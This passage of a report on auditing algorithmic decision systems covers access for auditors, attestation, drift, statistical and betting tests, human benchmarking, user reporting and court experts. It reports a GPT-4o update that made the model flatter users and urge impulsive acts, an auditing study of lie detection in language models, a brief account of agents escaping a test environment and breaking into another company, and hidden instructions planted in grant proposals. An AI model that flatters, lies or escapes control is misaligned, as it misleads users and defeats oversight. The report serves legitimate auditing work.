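Casper and colleagues' example of a stronger assurance concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. An auditor can query the model and look for signs of pandering in its conversations. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can also try to tell from it whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no method could do this, the model would have no information about the user's politics to pander to. In practice, the auditor would know only that the methods tried so far had failed, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect. They also accept that some query-only attacks on language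 models are competitive with white-box attacks, which use the model's internals. Their article surveys other people's experiments, mostly on large neural networks, so it is a weaker guide to auditing a simple credit formula.

Goyal and colleagues tested the argument by simulating auditors. They trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

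In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between small classifiers' average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except for the smallest auditors, while access to the model's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to identify the false answers. The researchers scored this by the chance that the auditor would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Full access raised the average to roughly 0.7.

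The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one inner layer averaged 0.92 on the same scale, slightly better than the 0.90 averaged by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to inner layers. Access to more layers improved the score by almost nothing. When the researchers tested the best-equipped auditors on unfamiliar kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, extra access made the results worse.

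The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from artificial data, so the exact numbers will not carry over to real systems. Still, the contrast between the tasks suggests that black-box access may be enough to measure a disparity if the operator answers honestly, but may not reveal cheating. Auditors rarely know in advance whether an operator is honest, but they can partly address this by comparing the operator's answers with an independent source, such as results that recruited users received.

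Other recent results also suggest that access to a model's internals does not always help auditors much. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had the language model GPT-6 Astra examine programs that predict how stroke patients will fare. It wrote simplified copies of two neural networks. Its copies explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs when it could only query them, and 95.1 per cent when it also had their parameters. Queries were also enough for it to find most of the faults that the researchers had planted in other copies of the models. But the networks were small, and the auditor could submit any number of invented patients in one query and receive an exact numerical score for each. Many commercial interfaces offer less access than this. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026)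 compared kinds of evidence for audit reports in 60 cases. Packages that combined internal and external evidence looked promising, but they were also larger and more varied, so the internal evidence may not have been the reason.

Outside testers also need enough time and scope. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and time without defining the word. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed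 in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

### Letting an expert see a trade secret

Companies that refuse deeper access usually say that a leak would help their competitors. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. A company can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers and return only the results, or give the auditor a mock model on which to develop tests for the real one. It can also admit auditors to a secure room on its premises, as nuclear plants admit international inspectors. Contracts can impose confidentiality and bar conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors. Some results would still let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, and someone has to settle disputes about particular requests. But AI developers regularly hire researchers from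 one another, and those employees may carry more secrets to a competitor than an auditor would.

The murder case *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) shows how much the terms of access matter. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a DNA program that does the same kind of work as STRmix. Analysts could not interpret the swabs from two guns by ordinary methods, but TrueAllele linked Pickett to one of the guns. No New Jersey court had yet found the program reliable, so the trial judge held a *Frye* hearing to determine whether the relevant scientists generally accepted it. The defence wanted the source code and the records of the program's development and testing.

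TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence expert, a systems engineer called Nathaniel Adams, inspect the code while supervised and filmed. He could take notes only by hand, could not run the code, and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach. Cybergenetics' co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. Adams wanted to run the code, copy short extracts into a report and consult specialists in other fields. The defence offered to keep everything confidential, file it under seal and exclude anyone with an interest in a competing product. The company relaxed a few conditions but kept most, and the trial judge refused the defence's request.

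The appeal court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the source code and related documents of novel DNA software under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it. In deciding whether the need exists, a judge considers four things:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from expert testimony
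- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- any other circumstances particular to the case.

The court also said that a protective order must have "teeth". According to Criminal Legal News, the sanctions the court mentioned included suspension of a professional licence and criminal contempt.

The prosecution had cited 36 validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written or co-written six of those. None tested whether the code correctly carried out the intended method. Upturn, a group that intervened in the case, said all of them covered versions older than the one used on Pickett's samples. Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to allow independent examination of the code, but many had relied on an early ruling that rested on two of Perlin's studies.

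The court's other main evidence is more open to dispute. The court pointed to errors in STRmix and in FST, a program developed by New York City's medical examiner, as proof that code review finds what validation misses. When the prosecution asked the court to reconsider, it argued, according to Cybergenetics, that testing had exposed the problems in both programs. In its opinion, the court concedes this for STRmix but says code review was crucial for FST, because it revealed that the program dropped some of the DNA data from its calculations without telling the user. The concession weakens the case for reading code as a substitute for testing, but Adams had asked to do both, and the company's terms would have prevented the expert from running the code under examination. The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable, and a defendant still needs an expert who can justify the request.

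### Proving which model ran

An auditor who has examined a model in a secure room still needs to know that the operator goes on using the same one. A hash can help. It is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Remote attestation uses hashes to let an outsider check which software a distant computer has loaded. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how a public agency could use it when a language model helps to score grant proposals and applicants must not learn the scoring rules:

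1. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software.
2. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including its operator. At start-up the processor hashes what it has loaded there and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signature also covers a fresh number from the outside checker, so nobody can reuse an old report.
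3. The checker compares the result with the published list.
4. For each proposal, the software signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the applicant's file and of the text that the model read.

An appeal board could then confirm, without seeing the model, that the approved model had scored the right file and that nobody had altered the score. It would not learn whether the score was fair or the scoring rules were sensible. It would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the hardware had no hidden flaw. If the agency kept its own list of approved versions, it could approve a bad one, so Bicakci recommends having an independent body keep the list. The system also relies on software outside the protected area to remove hidden instructions to the model from each proposal, and that software may miss some.

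Zero-knowledge proofs of the kind Kroll and colleagues proposed would remove the need to trust the chip, but Bicakci considers them far too demanding computationally for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Bicakci's own scheme is a design, with no trial or measurements of its overhead. If it worked, an auditor could tie test results to a particular hash. Updating the model would change the hash, so anyone checking the records could see that the tests no longer covered the version in use.

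## Testing a system throughout its use

A matching hash proves that an operator still runs the version an auditor tested, but that version may perform worse than it did in the test, because a model keeps applying patterns from past cases after the cases change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a paper on a US Veterans Health Administration tool, gives two main causes of this drift in medicine: the patients change, or the predicted outcome becomes more or less common. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, began to issue more alerts, which probably disrupted care or wasted emergency teams' time.

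Hospitals usually validate such programs on records held back from the original data, later records from the same hospital, or records from another hospital. *Validation is not enough* accepts that these methods can estimate performance under conditions like those in the test data, but argues that those conditions rarely last in everyday use. Staff change how they record symptoms, managers replace the computer system, and doctors adopt new treatments.

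A system's own decisions can also change the data by which people judge it. Suppose a tax office's program sends most inspectors to restaurants. They find evasion where they look, so next year's records contain more restaurant cases, and a model retrained on them sends still more inspectors to restaurants, even if builders now evade more tax. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that such loops can amplify bias, and point out that people use systems in ways the designers did not foresee, as happened with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into posting abuse in 2016.

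Sometimes the operator does not know that the system has changed. Many organisations rent a language model over the internet from a provider, which can alter it without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour for more than four months, researchers asked 189 of these services for a single word or word fragment, together with the probabilities that the model had assigned to the possible answers. A sudden shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. They found 37 suspected changes, at 29 services from seven providers. Two of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not discuss details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A shift in the probabilities gives the customer a reason to test again, though it does not show that the service got worse. Unannounced changes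 also affect audits. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

An update can also harm some people while improving a system's average accuracy. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses research on "negative flips", cases that an old version got right and a new one gets wrong. If an update raises accuracy on 10,000 cases from 90 to 92 per cent, it may have corrected 500 decisions and introduced errors in 300 others. The people affected by those 300 errors may have something in common, so a tester should compare the versions case by case as well as in total.

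In *Before the National Telecommunication and Information*, a response to an American government consultation, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023) recommend requiring developers to show again, after any change, even a repair, that the whole system meets its specification, because changes often have side effects in unexpected places. This is a good rule for a benefits program that changes twice a year. It is hard to apply to a system that adjusts itself after every decision, where the practical choice is to monitor the results continuously.

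### An update that passed its tests

Rerunning the old tests after each change will not catch a fault that those tests never measured. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

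OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. The company ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, along with safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. Experts also spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with other users'.

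The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published principles discouraged sycophantic behaviour. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores and satisfied users, and released the update.

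A bigger trial would probably not have changed that decision. People tend to like agreement, so a sycophantic model scores well on a test that counts approval, and testing it with ten times as many users would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI needed a different measure, but the only people who had noticed the problem before release could not quantify it.

OpenAI monitored users' feedback and internal signals for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, and OpenAI could end it quickly because it had kept a working earlier version. A benefits agency with a similar fault in its system would also have had to find the people it had refused during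 those five days and reconsider their claims.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. This is the company's own account, but its main admission, that managers overrode a warning that turned out to be right, goes against the company's interest.

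### How many cases a test needs

Once an auditor has a suitable measure, the next problem is collecting enough cases. Suppose that a benefits agency refuses 10 per cent of claims from one group, and the auditor wants to know if it refuses 12 per cent of claims from another. The usual plan accepts a 5 per cent chance of an alarm when the two rates are equal (the significance level) and asks for an 80 per cent chance of an alarm when they really do differ by that much (the power). The number of cases needed from each group is then roughly

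n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,830

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the gap between the rates, so small gaps take many more cases to detect. A gap of four points (10 against 14 per cent) would take about 1,030 cases per group, and a gap of one point about 14,700.

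If the agency decides 400 claims a month from the smaller group, the auditor will need nearly ten months to collect 3,830 of them. By then, if the extra refusals are all mistakes, about 77 people will have lost benefits they were due. Testing more often does not increase the number of claims decided each month, so a small agency may have to pool its results with other agencies' or accept that it can detect only large gaps.

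Tests can also miss rare failures. If a system fails once in every 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore conclude, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. In general, when no failures are seen, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of tests. An agency with 50,000 cases a month whose system passed all 3,000 tests could still make about 50 serious errors every month.

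Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests a fair system every month on fresh data, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding it unfair, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Five independent comparisons each month would raise this to about 95 per cent.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the twelve tests, so that each has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of a false alarm. This keeps the yearly risk below 5 per cent, but detecting the two-point gap in any one month takes about 6,700 cases per group instead of 3,830. The number of tests must also be fixed in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who adds each new case to the old ones, recalculates every time and stops at the first result below 5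 per cent will certainly find a fair system unfair eventually.

### Testing by betting

Sequential tests let an auditor look at the results after every case without losing control of false alarms. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, present one as a game in which a sceptic bets that a system is unfair. For two groups of benefit claimants, it would work like this:

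1. The sceptic starts with £1.
2. Before each round, the sceptic chooses a stake, using only what earlier rounds have shown. Say that it is a quarter of the money, on the proposition that the agency refuses group A more often than group B.
3. The auditor draws one claim from each group. If the agency refused only the claimant from group A, the sceptic's money grows by a quarter. If it refused only the claimant from group B, the money shrinks by a quarter. If it treated both alike, nothing changes.
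4. The sceptic carries all the money into the next round and may change the stake, or bet the other way.
5. If the money ever reaches £20, the auditor concludes that the system is unfair.

Each round multiplies the money by 1 + λ(A − B), where λ is the stake and A and B are 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. When the refusal rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely and no choice of stakes makes the game profitable on average. If 1,000 sceptics each bet £1 against a fair system and stop if they reach £20, they will on average have £1,000 between them, no matter how long they play, so on average no more than 50 of them can have stopped with £20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent over the whole audit, however many times the auditor checks the results. Raising the target to £100 would lower that limit to 1 per cent.

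If the system is unfair, the money tends to grow, and it grows faster when the gap is wider. Chugg and colleagues use a formula that starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it as evidence comes in. An auditor who knew the best stake from the start would need about 2,900 pairs of claims, on average, to detect refusal rates of 10 and 12 per cent with the £20 target, and about 4,500 with the £100 target. Cutting false alarms to a fifth therefore takes about one and a half times as many pairs. An auditor who has to learn the stake will take longer in both cases.

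The method suits deployed systems in other ways. It can allow for data that oversample some regions or groups, and it does not assume that refusal rates stay constant. If a gap opens in the second year and persists, the sceptic's money will eventually grow, though a gap that opens and closes again may go undetected. The auditor can also set a tolerance, so that a gap of one point, for instance, does not count as unfair. One refinement seems less suitable for legal use, because a court would probably not accept a finding that depends on a random draw. If the audit has to end before the money reaches £20, the auditor may draw one random number to decide the result, and a sceptic with £8 would then have a 40 per cent chance of a finding of unfairness.

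In experiments on credit, census and health insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared betting with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch. Without a correction for repeated testing, the ordinary test raised far more false alarms than its permitted rate. With a correction, it was slow, and it sometimes still exceeded that rate when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. Betting stayed within its permitted rate and was nearly always the fastest method at any given rate of false alarms. The researchers did not compare it with other sequential tests, so the results are stronger evidence for sequential testing in general than for betting in particular.

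The time a sequential test saves depends on how bad the system is. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, used a different sequential method on models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They allowed a gap of five points between men and women, and up to 4,000 queries. When the real gap was about 17 points, the auditor needed about 200 queries on average. With a gap of about nine points, the auditor needed around 2,400, and at least a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict.

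The same researchers also compared how often the models correctly identified high-earning men and high-earning women. On one set of data the gaps were about eight percentage points, and 70 to 80 per cent of the runs were inconclusive. A conventional test got those cases right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because it examined every record the researchers had used to calculate the correct answer. An audit plan should specify in advance what happens after an inconclusive result, because an operator will want to treat it as a pass.

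### Real changes and ordinary variation

Even a stable model's monthly figures fluctuate. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) used records of 1.3 million loans to study models that predict which American mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, and a model can badly underestimate how many will do so while still ranking borrowers correctly by how likely they are to repay early. A simple adjustment can correct the underestimate, but a model that ranks borrowers wrongly needs a review. The difference matters to banks because their supervisors expect them to review their models.

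Xu simulated how the monthly measure of ranking accuracy would have varied if the link between the scores and early repayment had never changed. For a model retrained every January, the simulation reproduced 78 per cent of the variance from 2004 to 2015 and 70 per cent from 2016 to 2025. The margins of error are wide (the second figure could be as low as 48 per cent), but a bank that investigated every fall in the measure would often be investigating random variation.

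Xu also shows that an auditor who wants faster warnings must accept more false alarms. One monitor accumulates evidence that the link has weakened past a fixed limit, and the chance that it will ever raise a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. Another starts afresh every month and compares the periods, so that years of good performance cannot hide a recent change. It will eventually raise a false alarm, but on average this takes at least 20 months. Xu ran both from January 2016 on a model that had not been retrained since 2015. The restarting monitor signalled a decline in April 2018. The other had raised no alarm by the end of the test, because the link had changed but remained on the right side of the limit. The restarting monitor therefore suits an operator who wants to hear about any change, however small, and can budget for a wasted investigation every couple of years.

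Auditors looking for weaknesses usually want to choose each case based on the result of the last one, which ordinary statistical tests do not allow. Zhou and colleagues adapt betting to this kind of search. The auditor bets that the system performs below a set standard for some sizeable group of cases, and may switch to another group at any time. In their experiments, as few as 20 cases were sometimes enough for a sound conclusion. Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass supports a general claim about the system only if the search would eventually have found any failing group that existed. Otherwise, it shows only that one auditor's search found none.

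All these methods need outcomes to analyse, but a lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime it can watch for changes in the applicants or the scores, though many such changes are harmless. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes newer sequential tests that respond only to changes likely to damage performance, and adds that nobody had yet applied them to the evidence organisations use for governance. Support for these tests so far comes from mathematics, simulations and old data.

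### Reserving cases for human decision

Once a machine handles every case that people used to decide, nobody can tell whether the people would have done better. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes that government agencies keep making this comparison through "prospective benchmarking". The agency has its staff decide a random share of incoming cases without the machine's help, then compares the results with those of the machine-assisted cases.

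Random selection is essential because it spreads keen managers and difficult cases about equally between the two sides of a comparison. The US Social Security Administration tried a tool that groups similar disability cases so that staff can work through them together, and compared the offices that volunteered to use it with those that refused. But the offices that volunteered may have had keener managers, who would have reduced errors and delays even without the tool.

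A continuing comparison also makes it harder for an agency to redefine success. In the 1990s the Clinton administration called Sunnyvale, California, a model because it measured every department's performance. When the city's overall index fell, it changed the weights, and when that did not help, it abandoned the index.

Suppose that an agency decides 50,000 cases a month and reserves 2 per cent of them, or 1,000. If reviewers find errors in 5 per cent of those decisions, the margin of error at the 95 per cent level is

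1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points, so the underlying rate probably lies between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. To compare people with the machine, the agency would have reviewers check 1,000 machine-assisted cases as well, and the margin on the difference would be about 1.9 points. One month's sample could expose a machine that made twice as many errors as the staff, but not one that was slightly worse. After a year, with 12,000 reserved cases, the margin on the staff's error rate falls to about 0.4 points. Small groups remain a problem. A minority that brings 5 per cent of the claims would have only 50 cases in a month's sample, with a margin of about six points, so the agency might reserve a larger share of that group's cases.

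Someone still has to decide what counts as an error, since people make mistakes too. Suppose the machine also decides each reserved case, but the staff do not see its decision. If the staff wrongly decide 10 per cent of the cases and the machine 5 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 14 per cent. An agency that treated the human answer as correct would put the machine's error rate at 14 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. Independent reviewers who do not know which decision came from the machine should settle the disagreements. They should also examine some cases in which both agreed, because staff and machine can make the same mistake.

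Benchmarking, which compares decisions made with and without the software, becomes less informative as staff grow used to the software. Engstrom and Ho give the example of Insight, a Social Security Administration program that flags possible errors in draft decisions. They worry that staff who have worked with Insight will learn to look for what it flags and miss everything else, even when it is switched off. The two sets of decisions could then agree closely because both miss the same errors. They suggest including staff who had substantial experience before the software arrived, but those people eventually retire. An agency that wants to keep making the comparison would have to keep training some staff without the software. Engstrom and Ho also count preserving human expertise as a benefit of benchmarking, because an agency whose staff no longer know how to decide cases cannot easily correct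 or replace its software.

The reserved cases can also show whether people are actually supervising the machine. If staff who see its recommendation almost always follow it, while staff who do not see it often decide otherwise, the person nominally in charge is probably deferring to the machine. Reserved cases also help with feedback loops, because when a loan officer approves someone the machine would have refused, the lender finds out whether that person repays. It would not have learned this if the machine had made the decision.

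There are two obvious objections to reserving cases. If each case takes an hour, 1,000 cases a month would occupy six or seven full-time staff, and if the machine is better, 1,000 people a month will get a worse service. But nobody knows whether the machine is better until someone has made the comparison. This reason for reserving cases weakens as evidence accumulates, so the share could reasonably shrink after a few years of good results, though not to zero while drift remains possible.

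Staff may also have reasons to distort the results. Those who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the reserved cases, and those who like the system may imitate it. Engstrom and Ho suggest having teams review the cases, and add that unusually careful work would at least give the agency better examples for improving the system. They do not say how many cases to reserve, how often to repeat the exercise or who may order an agency to withdraw a tool. They doubt that agencies will volunteer, since officials gain more from announcing successes than from looking for failures. Someone outside the agency may have to impose the schedule, as happened with Meta's periodic reports under its settlement over advertising.

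### Reports from the people affected

Benchmarking and sequential tests both measure what the auditor has chosen in advance. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen to measure sycophancy, but users described it within days. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose to make such discoveries less dependent on luck. Under their scheme, people affected by a particular system report bad experiences to an administrator, who looks for patterns in the combined reports and acts on any that appear. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital), or an outside body.

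The American system for reporting side effects of vaccines already works this way. Doctors noticed early on that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Analysis of the combined reports later suggested that the added risk was confined to younger men. By contrast, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the banks, which must respond. This may help the person who complained, but it emphasizes settling each case, and it was mostly academics who found troubling patterns by studying the complaints together. Public databases of AI incidents mainly collect news stories about many systems, so nobody can use them to calculate how often any one system fails.

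In the GPT-4o case, users' reports came together on social media. Dai and colleagues suggest that the problem spread easily there because it affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that affects a few hundred people with an unusual medical history would not spread in the same way. Projects designed to collect reports can do better. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports from people who regretted watching videos on YouTube. It found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for the videos people regretted, and that people outside the English-speaking world fared worse, which was not obvious beforehand. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

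People choose whether to report harm, so the number of complaints can differ from the number of harms. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an administrator can still use reports to identify groups that suffer more harm than average. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects. Suppose that a group makes up 20 per cent of a bank's loan applicants and 35 per cent of those who report unfair treatment, which is 1.75 times its share. The group may simply be more likely to report harm. If the administrator assumes that it makes at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, then its rate of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The administrator can apply a sequential test as the reports arrive, with a correction for the number of groups examined.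 On records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the disparity.

The conclusion depends on the figure of 1.25, which cannot be worked out from the reports. A lack of reports is even harder to interpret. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but is half as likely to report it, its share of the reports will look normal. Many people also cannot tell that a system has wronged them, like the car buyers in Ayres's study who could not see what other customers paid. An administrator can check for unreported harm by contacting a random sample of people who did not complain and examining what happened to them.

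User reports are especially important for personalised systems, because an auditor with a new account does not see the answers that someone gets after using the system for a year. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that some harms emerge only over a long series of conversations, and that members of the same demographic group may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Cha also warns against leaving users to teach each system what harms them. This takes work and requires them to give up private information, and both burdens would fall most heavily on the minorities for whom the system already works badly.

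## Court-appointed technical experts

Volunteers in Mozilla's study reported which YouTube recommendations they regretted, but they could not make the company disclose what it had done about them. A court can order an operator to answer questions, repair its system and prove that the repair works. But few judges can read source code or design a statistical test, and the experts who appear in court usually work for one side. American federal judges can therefore appoint their own technical experts under the rules of civil procedure or the rules of evidence. In a few competition cases, they have also set up a technical committee, a standing group of experts that helps supervise a company's compliance with a judgment.

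### Masters and court experts

Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs masters, often called special masters. A master may do any work that the parties consent to. Without their consent, a judge may have a master recommend findings of fact in a trial without a jury only if there is "some exceptional condition" or the case needs an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages. A judge may also give a master pretrial or post-trial work that no available judge could do effectively and in time.

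A master would usually supervise an algorithm after the trial. Suppose a court finds that an agency's software unlawfully denies benefits to disabled claimants, and orders the agency to fix it. A master could examine the repaired software, test each later version and report to the judge. The master could also demand records from the agency and penalize it for withholding them, although only the judge could hold it in contempt. If the agency disputed one of the master's factual findings, the judge would have to decide the question anew, unless the parties had agreed to a narrower review. The judge divides the master's fees between the parties, taking into account their means and which of them is more responsible for the appointment.

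Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert witness. In a case about a program that an agency uses to process claims, the judge could ask a computer scientist to run 500 past claims through the program before trial and count the mistakes. The expert would have to tell both sides the results, and either side could question the expert under oath or call its own experts. An expert witness cannot order the agency to do anything, and normally has no further role once the court has heard the evidence.

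Judges have much less freedom to let a master work out whether a defendant broke the law. In 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of violating an earlier settlement by making computer manufacturers take its browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. The settlement allowed Microsoft to develop integrated products, so the dispute was largely about whether the two programs were one integrated product. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, as a special master to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law.

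Microsoft objected, and in *United States v. Microsoft* (1998) the appeals court cancelled Lessig's appointment. It held that neither the technical complexity of the case nor the wish for a quick answer was an exceptional condition, and that a judge could not hand over the central questions of a case against a party's will. Microsoft had also accused Lessig of bias because of a joking e-mail about its browser that he had sent to someone at its competitor Netscape, but the ruling did not depend on that. Rule 53 was revised in 2003, but it still requires an exceptional condition before a judge can appoint a master to recommend findings at trial without the parties' consent. A judge who has already found a violation can more easily appoint a master to supervise the remedy.

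A technical committee has only the powers given to it by the judgment that ends a case. Judge Amit Mehta set one up for Google's search business, and he explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that it helps the plaintiffs enforce the judgment without replacing their authority or the court's. The committee works mainly for the winning side, unlike a master, who reports to the judge, or an expert witness, who gives evidence to everyone. Its members also do not have to testify, whereas a Rule 706 expert must face questions from both sides. The winning side can be a private company. Mehta relied partly on a 2025 appeal ruling that approved such a committee in a case brought by the games company Epic over Google's app store.

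### Where the proposal came from

Several people contributed to the proposal to appoint technical masters for algorithms. Courts had already used masters for decades to supervise prisons and schools when Jackson chose Lessig, before most of the scholarship on algorithmic accountability existed. In 2008, Citron proposed inquisitorial quality control of benefits software. In *Big Data* (2013), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier imagined a profession of "algorithmists", some of whom would check the accuracy of predictions when a court or regulator required it. Kroll and colleagues later accepted confidential examination by a court.

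Jay Himes, Jason Nieh and Ron Schnell wrote *Antitrust Enforcement and Big Tech* (2021) after helping to enforce a later judgment against Microsoft. Himes was a lawyer for New York State, Nieh was a technical adviser to a group of states, and Schnell was general manager of the technical committee. Few people know the subject better, but they have an interest in regarding the work as worthwhile. Their experience was also entirely in competition law, and the committee was not looking for biased or mistaken decisions about individuals.

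### Microsoft's committee

The Justice Department and Microsoft settled a second and much larger case in 2001, and the court approved the terms in 2002. The settlement provided for a committee of three experts in software design and programming. The government and Microsoft chose one each, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it access to source code, but the judgment did not allow anyone to use the committee's findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings. Some states that refused to settle asked for a special master instead, but did not get one.

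The hardest part of the work concerned communications protocols, the rules a Windows computer uses to exchange messages with a server. Other companies needed these rules to make servers that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. The judgment gave Microsoft nine months to start licensing the protocols, but producing documents that an outside engineer could rely on took years.

Nobody could tell whether the documents were complete just by reading them, so the committee's engineers built test tools. They tried to write working software from the documents alone, and compared the documents with the messages Windows computers actually sent. If the software failed, or a message did not match its description, they had a specific fault to report. According to Himes, Nieh and Schnell and the parties' reports to the court, the committee had a staff of 40 by 2006, and Microsoft had deadlines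 of 7 and 17 days for dealing with documentation faults.

The deadlines made the slow progress easier to see, but they did not produce good documents. In 2006 Microsoft set out to rewrite them. The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but the court extended it to May 2011, largely because of this task.

In *Designing the Technical Committee*, a set of recommendations from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the Microsoft committee a success and attribute this largely to its access. It had people at Microsoft's offices, interviewed employees, read source code and tested products. It also turned the broad language of the judgment into measurable standards. This is a fair assessment of the technical work. The engineers tested a claim by trying to use what the company had supplied, and this method suits other systems. But accurate documents were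 meant to help competitors win customers, and a committee can do its job well without showing that the remedy achieved this.

### Setting up Google's search committee

Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements that accompany search results. His final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to share some of its search data with competitors and to syndicate its results and advertisements, which means supplying them for competitors to display on their own sites. The judgment lasts six years, and Mehta expected setting up the committee and its procedures to take the first year.

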